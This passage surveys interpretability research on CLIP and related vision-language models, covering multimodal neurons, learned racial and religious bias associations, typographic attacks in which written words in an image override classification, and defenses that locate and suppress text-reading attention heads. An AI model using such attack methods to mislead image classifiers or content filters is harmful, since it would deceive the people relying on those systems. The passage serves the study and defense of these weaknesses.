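Contrastive training may not be essential for such neurons. Goh and colleagues had an earlier version of the model that learned to predict text word by word, and they thought its features looked much the same. They gave no numbers, but the comparison suggests that learning from captions matters more than the choice of loss function.

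### One concept or several

Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the layer and judged 38 to be interpretable and 9 to be polysemantic, though with parts that each made sense. They could not interpret the other 3. The sample was small, so the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%, and the researchers relied on their own judgement to classify the neurons.

A neuron can also be interpretable without being monosemantic. OpenAI called these neurons extreme examples of "multi-faceted neurons", which respond to several distinct cases. Spiders and Spider-Man share a name and some imagery, so one label covers both, but someone checking whether a model can recognise dangerous animals would want to separate the two. Goh and colleagues compared the neurons to topics in a word embedding, which group things that people mention together.

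How strongly a neuron fires also affects what it appears to represent. The researchers labelled about 650 images that activated a "Donald Trump" neuron to different degrees. More than 90% of the images that activated it most were related to Trump. At lower levels it also fired for associates such as Mike Pence. A neuron that responds most to the word "Ghana" was harder to label. Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations are much more common, and they mostly reflected the ethnicity of the people in the picture. An auditor who looked only at the top images would name this neuron after a place and miss what it usually responds to.

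Some of the polysemantic neurons respond to concepts that are alike only in spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues could not rule out coincidence. If spelling does explain these groupings, they are a drawback of shared representations, because a model that cannot read would have no basis for confusing Philadelphia with the Philippines.

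Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, tested the match between colours and their names more systematically. They made 495,000 pictures of colour names written in the wrong colour on backgrounds of a third colour, such as the word "red" in green letters on yellow. They counted a neuron as multimodal only if it responded most strongly to the same colour as a word, as the colour of the letters and as the background. Some neurons passed, including some in fairly early layers, but many more responded only to writing, especially in the deepest layers. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes neurons in other CLIP models that respond to the shapes of letters, whatever the words mean. An auditor therefore can't assume that a colour and its name usually share a neuron, even though Goh and colleagues found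 one that fires for the colour yellow and for the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

### Harmful associations

OpenAI described neuron 1895 as a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism. The longer article mentions a terrorism neuron that responds to the Middle East, which is probably the same one. Either description fits the evidence, so the auditor partly chooses which concept to name the neuron after and which to call an association.

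Goh and colleagues also describe a neuron that responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror" and to pictures of "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To see whether the link went beyond this one neuron, they compared the whole layer's activations for pictures of different words. "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mostly because every picture showed black letters on white, so they subtracted the average activations over 10,000 English words. After the subtraction, "Terrorist" had a similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", higher than with any other word that did not contain "terror".

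This looks like an association learned from what people write online, rather than a single concept or an accidental mixture. The shared representation probably helped create it, since Goh and colleagues suggest that the image encoder picked up abstract topics, along with their biases, by learning to match text. It also made the association easier to find, because the researchers could test the neuron with thousands of words. An auditor of a model that can't read would have had to guess which photographs to try.

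Neuron 1257 fires for dark-skinned people and for gorillas. Both cases are visual, and OpenAI notes that other photo-tagging systems had already confused the two. An auditor could have found a neuron like this in a model trained only on images by looking at its top-activating pictures, so sharing representations across modalities made little difference here.

A neuron's top images also cannot show how often the association leads to wrong answers. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues measured this from outputs alone in *Evaluating CLIP* (2021). They used a different CLIP model, ViT-L/14, to classify 10,000 photographs of faces, with "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan" among the possible labels. The model gave one of these four labels to 14.4% of the images of Black people, compared with 7.6% for the next-highest group and none of the images of East Asian people.

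The test did not require access to the model's internals, but the researchers had to suspect the problem before putting "gorilla" on the list of labels. The results also depended on the other labels. Adding the label "child" halved the share of 10- to 19-year-olds whom the model classed as animals or criminals, from 29.5% to 14.7%. Looking at neurons can reveal an association before anyone has chosen the labels, and output tests can then measure the harm.

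CLIP's joint space for images and text also makes it possible to search for neurons starting from a sentence. Goh and colleagues took sentences such as "I feel confident" and traced which image neurons would raise a picture's similarity to each one. The neurons for "confident" included one for overweight people, those for "pressured" included one for Asian culture, and those for "accepted" included one for LGBT symbols. To check the method, they raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion while the model processed a blank image, and the score for the matching word went up. An auditor could use this method to find which visual cues a model associates with a sensitive word. It would not work on an image encoder without a matching text encoder.

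### Concepts without a neuron

OpenAI reported that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. But the researchers did not find a San Francisco neuron, or a neat combination of neurons for "California" and "city". They suspected that the model stored the city as a direction spread over many neurons, or in some more complicated form.

Most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and the Trump neuron helps to represent Mike Pence. CLIP also has far fewer emotion neurons than English has words for emotions, so it represents some emotions by combining neurons. Jealousy, for example, is roughly "success" plus "grumpy". An ImageNet classifier that used only three neurons per class on average had the right class among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time. That is surprisingly good for so few neurons, but the classifier leaves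 out much of the information in the model.

The concepts that have their own neuron also vary from model to model. Every CLIP model the researchers examined had an Australia neuron, but some had no neuron for the United Kingdom and seemed to represent it as part of Europe. Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every model. An auditor who can't find a neuron for a weapon or a public figure therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't recognise it, and needs to search for directions in activation space as well.

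### What a neuron adds to the output

Goh and colleagues mostly studied what makes a neuron fire. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) examines how neurons affect the model's output in CLIP ViT-B/32, whose image encoder is a 12-layer transformer.

The obvious test is to remove a neuron and see what changes, but other neurons often compensate. The neuron's direct contribution to the output is also tiny. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured what it contributes through the attention heads in later layers, which copy information from the image patches to the token that becomes the output. They call this the second-order effect. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$ and image $I$, it is

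$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\,\sum_{h}\,\sum_{i} \; p_i(I)\; a_i^{l',h}(I)\; P\,W^{l',h}\,\mathbf{w}_n$$

Here $p_i(I)$ is how strongly the neuron fires on patch $i$, and $\mathbf{w}_n$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream when it fires. The attention weight $a_i^{l',h}(I)$ is how much head $h$ in layer $l'$ attends to that patch. The head applies the matrix $W^{l',h}$ to the information it copies, and $P$ projects the result into the joint space. Only $p$ and $a$ depend on the image.

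When the researchers replaced these effects with their averages for all the neurons in layer 9 at once, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%. When they instead replaced the neurons' activations with their averages, which lets later layers compensate, accuracy fell only to 52.3%. Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in the joint space approximated each effect well enough to preserve accuracy.

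A single direction can still represent several concepts. Because the direction lies in the joint space, Gandelsman and colleagues could describe it as a weighted sum of text embeddings. For one neuron, the main descriptions included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a bullmastiff's neck folds, and the main single words included "yacht" and "cabriolet". The list alone is weak evidence of polysemanticity, because the method returns as many descriptions as requested. But the images on which the neuron had the largest effect also showed both cars and boats.

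Such overlaps can cause mistakes. The researchers looked for things that influential neurons wrongly link to a given class, then generated pictures that combined those things with an object from another class. In the most successful case, CLIP mistook an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures of dogs for deer across three runs, compared with 0.3 when they chose the neurons at random. For four other pairs of classes, the figure was between 5.3 and 8.0. These rates are low, but they show that an auditor can use knowledge of the neurons to predict errors.

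Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, came closer to repeating the 2021 study. They analysed the same kind of layer in RN50x16, a larger version of Goh and colleagues' model. The attention heads that follow this layer pool the image into one vector, and each head can send a neuron's signal in a different direction. When the researchers restricted every neuron to a single direction, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%, and with four directions per neuron it fell to 70.0%.

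They then split each neuron's contribution by head. One direction is enough for each neuron-head pair because the image can change only the size of the pair's contribution. The pairs were often more specific than the neurons. For example, one neuron responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head is largest for clothes with butterflies on them. Many pairs were still polysemantic, though less so than whole neurons. A label such as "butterfly" may therefore correctly describe what makes a neuron fire but be too coarse to describe what the neuron does.

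### How well people can interpret neurons

The judgements in the 2021 study came from the people who built the tools. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether outsiders could do as well. It covered 767 neurons and similar units from nine vision models, two of them CLIP models. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

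With real images as examples, participants were correct about 80% of the time for every model, with no clear difference between the CLIP models and the others. In CLIP, later layers were easier to interpret than early ones, a pattern that was much weaker in the same architectures trained only on ImageNet. Synthetic images from feature visualisation helped less than real images in every model the researchers tried them on, but they did not try them on the vision transformers.

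The new images in this test were the ones in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. The researchers made the task slightly harder for two models, one of them a CLIP model, by taking the new images from the 99th percentile instead. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. People can often recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly without being able to predict its ordinary behaviour. The images came from ImageNet, so the test did not examine whether people would expect a unit to respond to writing.

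Even the 80% may be too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with example images that gave almost no information about the unit. Participants should have had to guess, but they were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could apparently rule out the wrong image without understanding the unit. Correcting for this reversed the ranking of the two models.

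Colin and colleagues then designed a test without that shortcut. They used sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons and asked participants to click where a latent would fire in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, CLIP scored 79.7 and SigLIP 71.4. A transformer of the same size trained on ordinary class labels scored 86. DINOv3 and DINOv2, which were trained on images without any text or labels, did about as well as CLIP and SigLIP, scoring 79.6 and 71. The models differ in their training data and in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing, but it gives no sign that learning from text makes visual features easier for people to understand.

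### Similar neurons in language models

Neurons that link images to words can also arise without joint training. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a captioning model that combined an image encoder trained without text (BEIT) and a language model trained without images (GPT-J). Only the single linear layer connecting them was trained on captioned images.

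The translation from images into words happened inside GPT-J, not in that layer. The words closest to the layer's outputs matched the picture no better than words chosen from random vectors, scoring 19.17 against 19.22 on a measure where nouns from human captions scored 27.89. One neuron in GPT-J's layer 14, for example, fires on the parts of an image that show a horse and makes words such as "horses" and "ponies" more likely.

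Schwettmann and colleagues found such neurons by estimating how much each one raised the score of a noun in the caption. Removing the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, cut the probability of that noun by 80% on average. Removing as many random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Some of this difference is expected, because the researchers selected the neurons for their effect on that noun. But the selected neurons also picked out the right object in the image better than random ones did in all 12 categories tested.

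In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) measured how common multimodal neurons are in LLaVA 1.5, whose language model did train on images. For each of the model's 352,256 neurons, they took the 50 image-caption pairs that activated it most and checked whether it fired on visual tokens, text tokens or both. The table gives the share of neurons that showed the same one of these three patterns in more than 80% of their pairs.

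| Type of neuron | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|
| Fires on text only | 14.2% |
| Fires on images and text | 5.5% |
| Fires on images only | 5.4% |
| Fires weakly on both | 5.7% |

The remaining neurons, about 69%, had no clear type. Multimodal neurons were most common in the later layers. A neuron counted as multimodal if it fired on both parts of a pair, even if it was responding to a different concept in each. Xu and colleagues report that the concepts usually matched, but they base this on examples they inspected.

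They also had GPT-4o write descriptions of what a sample of neurons respond to. They tested each description by using it to predict the neuron's activations, with GPT-4o making the predictions for text and an image-segmentation model for pictures. For multimodal neurons, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.235 with the real activations, compared with 0.240 for text neurons and 0.160 for visual ones. An auditor could therefore describe the multimodal neurons about as well as the text neurons, but the descriptions left most of the behaviour of both unexplained.

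## Typographic attacks and the parts of CLIP that read

Some neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond both to a thing and to its written name, so writing in a picture can change how CLIP classifies the picture. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The photograph (reprinted in The Decoder's *openai discovers ai neuron previously known only from humans*) became the standard example of a typographic attack, in which writing placed in an image makes a model output the written word instead of what the image shows. In a more extreme case from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2% for a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it.

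### Why a label can override the picture

Suppose the image encoder has one feature that fires for both photographs of iPods and the word "iPod". Later layers receive only the strength of its activation, which is the same whether the cause is an iPod or a note with "iPod" written on it. Adding the note to a scene therefore has much the same effect as adding a real iPod. CLIP's finance neuron, which fires for both piggy banks and dollar signs, causes errors in this way.

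A typographic attack could work even if the encoder had separate features for the object and the word, as long as both moved the output towards the caption "an iPod". Contrastive training encourages the encoder to use written words this way, because captions often repeat words in the picture, such as the name on a shop front.

The classifier then compares the image's similarities to the two labels. Suppose the apple gives the image a similarity of 0.20 with "apple", and the note gives it a similarity of 0.25 with "iPod". At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, that difference of 0.05 gives "iPod" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 99.3%, even though the two similarities are close.

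The wrong answer is weak evidence that the model failed to represent the apple. A picture of an apple with a note saying "iPod" is related to iPods, and a list of one-word labels doesn't include the correct description. Only the activations can show whether the model still represents the apple.

### How often writing misleads models

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed hundreds of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. They also made a copy of each of the 1,162 photographs with the word covered in the note's colour. The models had to choose between the object's name and the written word, so a model that scored below 50% chose the written word more often than the object's name.

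| Model | Kind | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | Dual encoder | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, trained on LAION-2B | Dual encoder | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Dual encoder | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | Generative | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | Generative | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Generative | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Generative | 97.4% | 81.7% |
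| Claude Sonnet 4 | Generative | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Across 99 dual encoders, visible writing lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The number of parameters made no noticeable difference, but the training data did. Ten models with the same ViT-B/16 architecture scored between 68.4% and 91.8%, depending on the dataset. A model trained on the whole of one dataset scored 88.7%, while a model trained on image-caption pairs selected from it with OpenAI's CLIP scored 71.2%. Selecting with CLIP probably favored pairs in which the caption repeated words in the picture, which would have passed CLIP's weakness on to the new model.

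Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that generative models inherit the problem from their image encoders, since the LLaVA models all use the OpenAI encoder in the first row, but the encoder can't fully explain it. A LLaVA model they trained with a more robust encoder showed no clear gain. Gemma 3 takes its encoder from SigLIP, yet Gemma 3 12B scored 52.0%, while the eleven SigLIP models trained on Google's own data scored between 81.0% and 89.7%. The language model matters too, and larger ones usually did better. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the prompt changed little.

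More recent tests use questions about pictures instead of a choice between two names. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* reports results for several 2025 generative models on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions with misleading text in the images. On the hardest version, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 64.5% for Qwen3-VL 8B, from 95.3% to 50.3% for InternVL3.5 8B, and from 94.6% to 46.1% for Gemma 3 12B.

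### Tracing the written word through the encoder

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines how written words reach the output of five open reproductions of CLIP, from ViT-B with 144 attention heads to ViT-bigG with 576. The class token, which becomes each encoder's output, starts with no information about the image.

The researchers wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token's activations, one to identify the object and one to identify the written word.

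The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network, and was more than 99% accurate at the last layer of every model. Accuracy tended to rise after attention layers and fall after feed-forward layers, so Hufe and colleagues searched for the source among the attention heads. The pattern made the heads a reasonable place to start, but it does not rule out a role for the feed-forward layers, which may put the information into a form that a linear probe cannot easily use.

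They next measured how much attention each head pays to text. For this they added writing along the bottom of 10,000 photographs, so that they knew which patches contained it. The typographic attention score of head $i$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}(t)\, A^*_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A^*_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

Here $A^*_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ is the attention from the class token to patch $t$ of image $x$, and $\mathbb{1}(t)$ is 1 if the patch contains text and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all images in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. If, for one image, 10% of the class token's attention goes to itself, 30% to patches with text and 60% to the other patches, the head scores $0.30/0.90 \approx 0.33$ for that image.

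In ViT-B, most heads showed no preference for the text, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average. These heads were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy jumped only after the layers that contain them.

A high score shows where a head attends, but not what it passes on. The text was always at the bottom, so a head that attends more to the bottom of every picture would also score well. Hufe and colleagues therefore used the score only to decide which heads to test first.

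### Removing the heads that read

The selection procedure is greedy, meaning that it considers one head at a time and never reconsiders a choice:

1. Rank all heads by their typographic attention score.
2. Remove the next head on the list, along with those already selected, and measure accuracy on images with and without added text.
3. If accuracy on the images with text has not improved, skip this head. Stop after ten skips in a row.
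4. If it has improved, check the normal images. Stop if accuracy there is at least one percentage point below that of the intact model. Otherwise, add the head to the selection and return to step 2.

The researchers removed a head by zeroing its contribution to the class token, leaving its effect on the patches unchanged. They did not retrain the model. They call the selected heads a typographic circuit, which contains at most 10.1% of a model's heads.

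For comparison, they left the model intact and used a text detector to find and blur the writing in each picture. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with added text.

| Model | Heads removed | Intact model | Circuit removed | Text blurred instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
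| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Removing the circuit raised accuracy by up to 22.06 percentage points. On normal ImageNet-100 images, no model lost more than 0.66 points, and ViT-B gained 0.64. The losses were sometimes larger on images not used in the selection. ViT-L lost 1.17 points on photographs of food and 1.74 on aircraft.

Blurring the text worked better than removing the circuit in every model. Removing the circuit achieved 92% of the gain from blurring in ViT-B but only 67% in ViT-G, so written words probably also affect ViT-G through parts of the model outside the circuit. Someone who only wants a more robust classifier might prefer blurring, although it requires running a text detector on every image. Removing the circuit is more informative for an auditor because it shows which parts of the model cause the error.

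The procedure also worked on WhyLesionCLIP, a model for classifying skin lesions. Added text lowered its accuracy on one set of melanoma images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the circuit raised it to 81.4%.

Hufe and colleagues tested causation in a second way, which leaves the heads in place and changes only how much attention they pay to the image. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to copy needs somewhere to put its attention. The heads in the circuit seem to use the class token itself for this, as an attention sink. The researchers set the class token's attention to itself to a chosen value $\alpha$ and rescaled the attention to the patches to fill the rest:

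$$A^{\alpha}_{i,\ell} = \left[\,\alpha,\;\; A^*_{i,\ell}\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\lVert A^*_{i,\ell}\rVert}\,\right]$$

If a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the class token, 0.6 to text and 0.2 to other patches, setting $\alpha$ to 0.6 reduces the text's share to 0.3 and the other patches' share to 0.1. Raising $\alpha$ in these few heads alone made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective.

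The strongest of these heads in ViT-B can also serve as a text detector. Given one picture with added text and one without, it attends more to the patches of the picture with text 88.7% of the time. Many of the apparent mistakes were photographs that already had watermarks or copyright notices. A linear classifier trained for the same job separated the two sets perfectly, so an auditor who compared only the scores would have chosen it. But it was the worse detector, because it had learned to recognise the artificially added text and missed much of the writing already in the photographs.

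### Other ways to find the circuit

A sparse autoencoder can find features for writing even near the end of the encoder, where information about words and objects has already reached the class token. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained one on the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. They selected latents that were more active on average when they added text to the images, and latents with similar directions. In total, they selected 495 of the 49,152 latents, about 1%.

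Setting these latents to zero raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on a set of about 180 photographs of objects with handwritten notes. Accuracy rose by only 6 and 4 points on two other sets, and fell by 0.7 points on ImageNet. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that adds a learned token to the class names and doesn't change the image encoder, reached 83% on the photographs with handwritten notes. Using both methods gave 88%, so they seem to correct partly different errors.

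Both Dyslexify and this use of an autoencoder require the auditor to know in advance that writing is the problem. Dyslexify also requires images with class labels. *Label-Free Localization* requires no labels and, in one version, no added text. It trains a sparse dictionary on the last fifth of the encoder's layers, with a separate set of latents for each attention head. It scores each latent with Clarity, the measure of image similarity that Qin and colleagues used for Sparse CLIP. A latent for writing scores low because it responds to images that look different from one another, such as book covers, street signs and watermarked photographs, whereas a latent for cats responds to images that look alike. The method selects heads whose average score is at least one standard deviation below the average for their layer.

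The researchers also tried a second score, which measures how strongly attention to patches with text activates each latent. This score requires added text but hardly any labels. They then shifted all the attention of the selected heads to the class token, as in Hufe and colleagues' test with $\alpha = 1$.

The table gives average accuracy for five CLIP models. RTA-100 is a set of 1,000 images with misleading text.

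| Method | Normal images | RTA-100 | Handwritten notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| Heads with low Clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% |
| Heads with high text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% |

Suppressing the heads with low Clarity lowered the largest model's score on normal images by 3.3 points, a larger drop than average. Suppressing them only on images where they were unusually active reduced the drop to 0.4 points but gave less protection against typographic attacks.

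Choosing the right heads matters. When the researchers suppressed equally many random heads from the same layers, the average change in accuracy on images with added text ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model. Accuracy on normal images fell by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points. In the largest model, though, suppressing the best of 20 random sets raised accuracy on images with added text by 12.6 points, almost as much as the 12.8 from suppressing the heads with low Clarity.

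The selected heads also respond to unreadable glyphs. Replacing the words with scrambled glyphs barely changed how the text attribution score ranked the heads of ViT-B/16, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In the larger ViT-H/14, the correlation was 0.79. "Script head" would therefore be a more accurate name than "word head", though even that may be too specific for ViT-B/16, where a plain strip along the edge of the picture identified the important heads nearly as well as text did. Such strips worked much less well in ViT-H/14.

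### What the model loses

Making CLIP more resistant to misleading text also makes it worse at reading. Hufe and colleagues tested whether their altered models could pick the word shown in an image from a short list. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for ViT-B, from 74.8% to 54.5% for ViT-bigG, and from 63.5% to 51.3% for ViT-H, the smallest drop. *Label-Free Localization* does not measure this loss, although the heads it identifies respond to script of every kind and its intervention protects more strongly against misleading text.

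Whether removing the circuit is worthwhile depends on what the model is used for. Classifying skin lesions rarely requires reading text. But removing the circuit from a content filter would make it worse at detecting threats or slogans that appear only as writing in the image. Hufe and colleagues recommend their altered models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of being able to read.

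Reading and robustness don't always conflict in generative models. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models made LLaVA both more resistant to misleading text and better at tasks that require reading. A generative model also receives a question, which can indicate whether the writing in an image matters, while a CLIP image encoder produces its vector without any information about what it will be compared with.

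### Which layer to inspect

An auditor can reach opposite conclusions about the same encoder by looking at different layers. A probe for the written word finds little in the class token at an early layer, which suggests that the encoder doesn't read. At the last layer, the same probe identifies the word almost perfectly. By then the word and the object both contribute to the output vector, so comparing that vector with a caption gives one score that combines their effects. In the layers between, a small set of attention heads supplies much of the information about the writing, and an auditor can measure and remove it there with little effect on the information about the object.

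The early result also applies only to the class token. Hufe and colleagues did not probe the patch tokens, which must contain some information about the writing before any head can copy it. Generative models such as LLaVA pass the patch tokens to a language model. Dyslexify leaves these tokens unchanged, so it may not protect a generative model built on the same encoder.

The evidence from generative models is mixed. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports substantial gains on RIO-Bench from intervening on the image encoders of several of these models. *Label-Free Localization*, also from the University of Virginia, reports gains of at most 2.4 points on the same benchmark for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, and no clear gain for InternVL3.5. For Gemma 3 12B, suppressing random heads worked about as well as the paper's method except on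 the hardest questions. An auditor who finds a typographic circuit in a dual encoder should therefore test it again in any generative model that uses the encoder.

Shared representations can also distort the tools used to find these heads. The Clarity score normally compares images in CLIP's own joint space, where two unrelated pictures with the same word on them lie close together. If the test images contain only a few different words, a latent that responds to writing can look as coherent as one that responds to cats. With only five words, the correlation between the Clarity ranking and each head's measured effect fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16, and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14. Comparing the same images with DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, restored the correlations to 0.59 and 0.28.

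## Sparse autoencoders on joint embeddings: one feature per concept or one per modality

The CLIP neurons and attention heads discussed so far process only images. If CLIP has one feature for both a photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog", an auditor should find it in the joint embedding space. To look for it, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on image and text embeddings together. The autoencoder may learn a single "dog" latent that fires for both, or it may learn one latent for photographs of dogs and another for captions about them, which is called a modality split. If the concept is split, an auditor who has found the text latent still needs to find the image latent.

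### Most latents fire for only one modality

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found a split between modalities in almost every case they examined. They trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of COCO photographs and captions, using CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, a model that learns by predicting the next piece of its input. They used BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep only the largest activations in each batch, so that an input has $K$ active latents on average, with no penalty on active latents.

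Write $f_i$ for the activation of latent $i$. Its modality score is the share of its average activation that comes from images:

$$m_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[f_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[f_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[f_i]}$$

Scores range from 0 for a latent that fires only on texts to 1 for one that fires only on images. A latent with an average activation of 0.03 on images and 0.01 on texts scores 0.75. In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. When the researchers weighted each latent by how much it was used, latents for a single modality made up almost all of the total weight.

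Papadimitriou and colleagues used each latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ as a classifier to separate images from texts. Many of the most-used latents separated them very well, but a substantial number did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. These latents fire for only one modality even though their directions carry almost no information about modality, so they don't just record whether the input is an image or a text.

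The researchers attribute this split to the autoencoder's cutoff. Suppose photographs of dogs score 0.30 along the "dog" direction, captions about dogs score 0.26, and everything else scores about zero. The direction then barely distinguishes images from texts in general. But if the autoencoder keeps only the largest activations in the batch, and the cutoff falls at 0.28, the latent fires for every photograph of a dog and for no caption about one. Part of the split may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the model under study.

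To find latents that correspond across the split, the researchers computed a bridge score for every pair of latents:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[f_i(\mathbf{u})\,f_j(\mathbf{v})\right]\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)$$

The average runs over matching images $\mathbf{u}$ and captions $\mathbf{v}$. The score is high if latent $i$ tends to fire on an image when latent $j$ fires on its caption, and the two latents have similar directions. For example, an image latent for surfboards has high scores with a cluster of text latents for related descriptions. An auditor could use these scores to find the image latents that correspond to a text latent, but would often find several candidates.

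Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested whether the latents reappear when the analysis is rerun. They trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, each with 4,096 latents and a different random start. They paired the latents of two runs so that the paired directions were as similar as possible, and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.16 for all 4,096 latents, but 0.92 for the 512 most-used latents, which carry about 99% of the total activation. The most-used latents also stayed much the same when the training data varied from five images per text to five texts per image.

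The stable latents represent common concepts, such as "red" or "two women". The unstable ones include coherent but rare concepts, such as yaks. This is awkward for auditors because the hazards worth searching for are probably also rare.

### Measuring whether a latent has one meaning

A modality score shows when a latent fires, but not whether the things that activate it belong together. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure this with a monosemanticity score. It takes four steps:

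1. Run $N$ images through an outside encoder and compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair. The researchers mostly used DINOv2, the image model trained without captions.
2. Record the latent's activation on each image and rescale the activations to run from 0 to 1, giving $\tilde{a}_n$.
3. Weight each pair of images by $\tilde{a}_n\tilde{a}_m$, so that a pair counts only if the latent fires on both.
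4. Take the weighted average of the similarities, leaving out pairs of an image with itself:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde{a}_n\tilde{a}_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde{a}_n\tilde{a}_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Under it, a latent that fires on 10 images out of 1,000 could score at most 0.0001, so the reported scores of up to 1 only make sense as weighted averages.

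Suppose a latent fires at 1.0 and 0.8 on two pictures of parrots and at 0.1 on a picture of a ruler. The parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the ruler picture. The latent scores 0.67, but it would score 0.32 if it fired at 1.0 on the ruler.

Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on several layers of CLIP ViT-L/14's image encoder and on its final output. The best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01. The best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86 in autoencoders no wider than the layer, so sparsity helps even without extra width. In autoencoders 64 times as wide as the layer, the best latent scored 1.00, but a latent that fires on only two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1. Across all latents, scores were highest in autoencoders four times as wide as the layer. At the largest widths, they were lower than in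 the narrowest autoencoder.

The score agrees fairly well with human judgement. The researchers showed 71 people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two neurons or latents and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. People chose the set from the higher-scoring neuron or latent 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

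The choice of outside encoder affects what counts as one meaning. DINOv2 learned from images alone, so a latent that fires for both dogs and pictures of the word "dog" would probably score low, even if an auditor considers them one concept. DINOv2 also can't process captions, so a latent that never fires on text can still get a perfect score.

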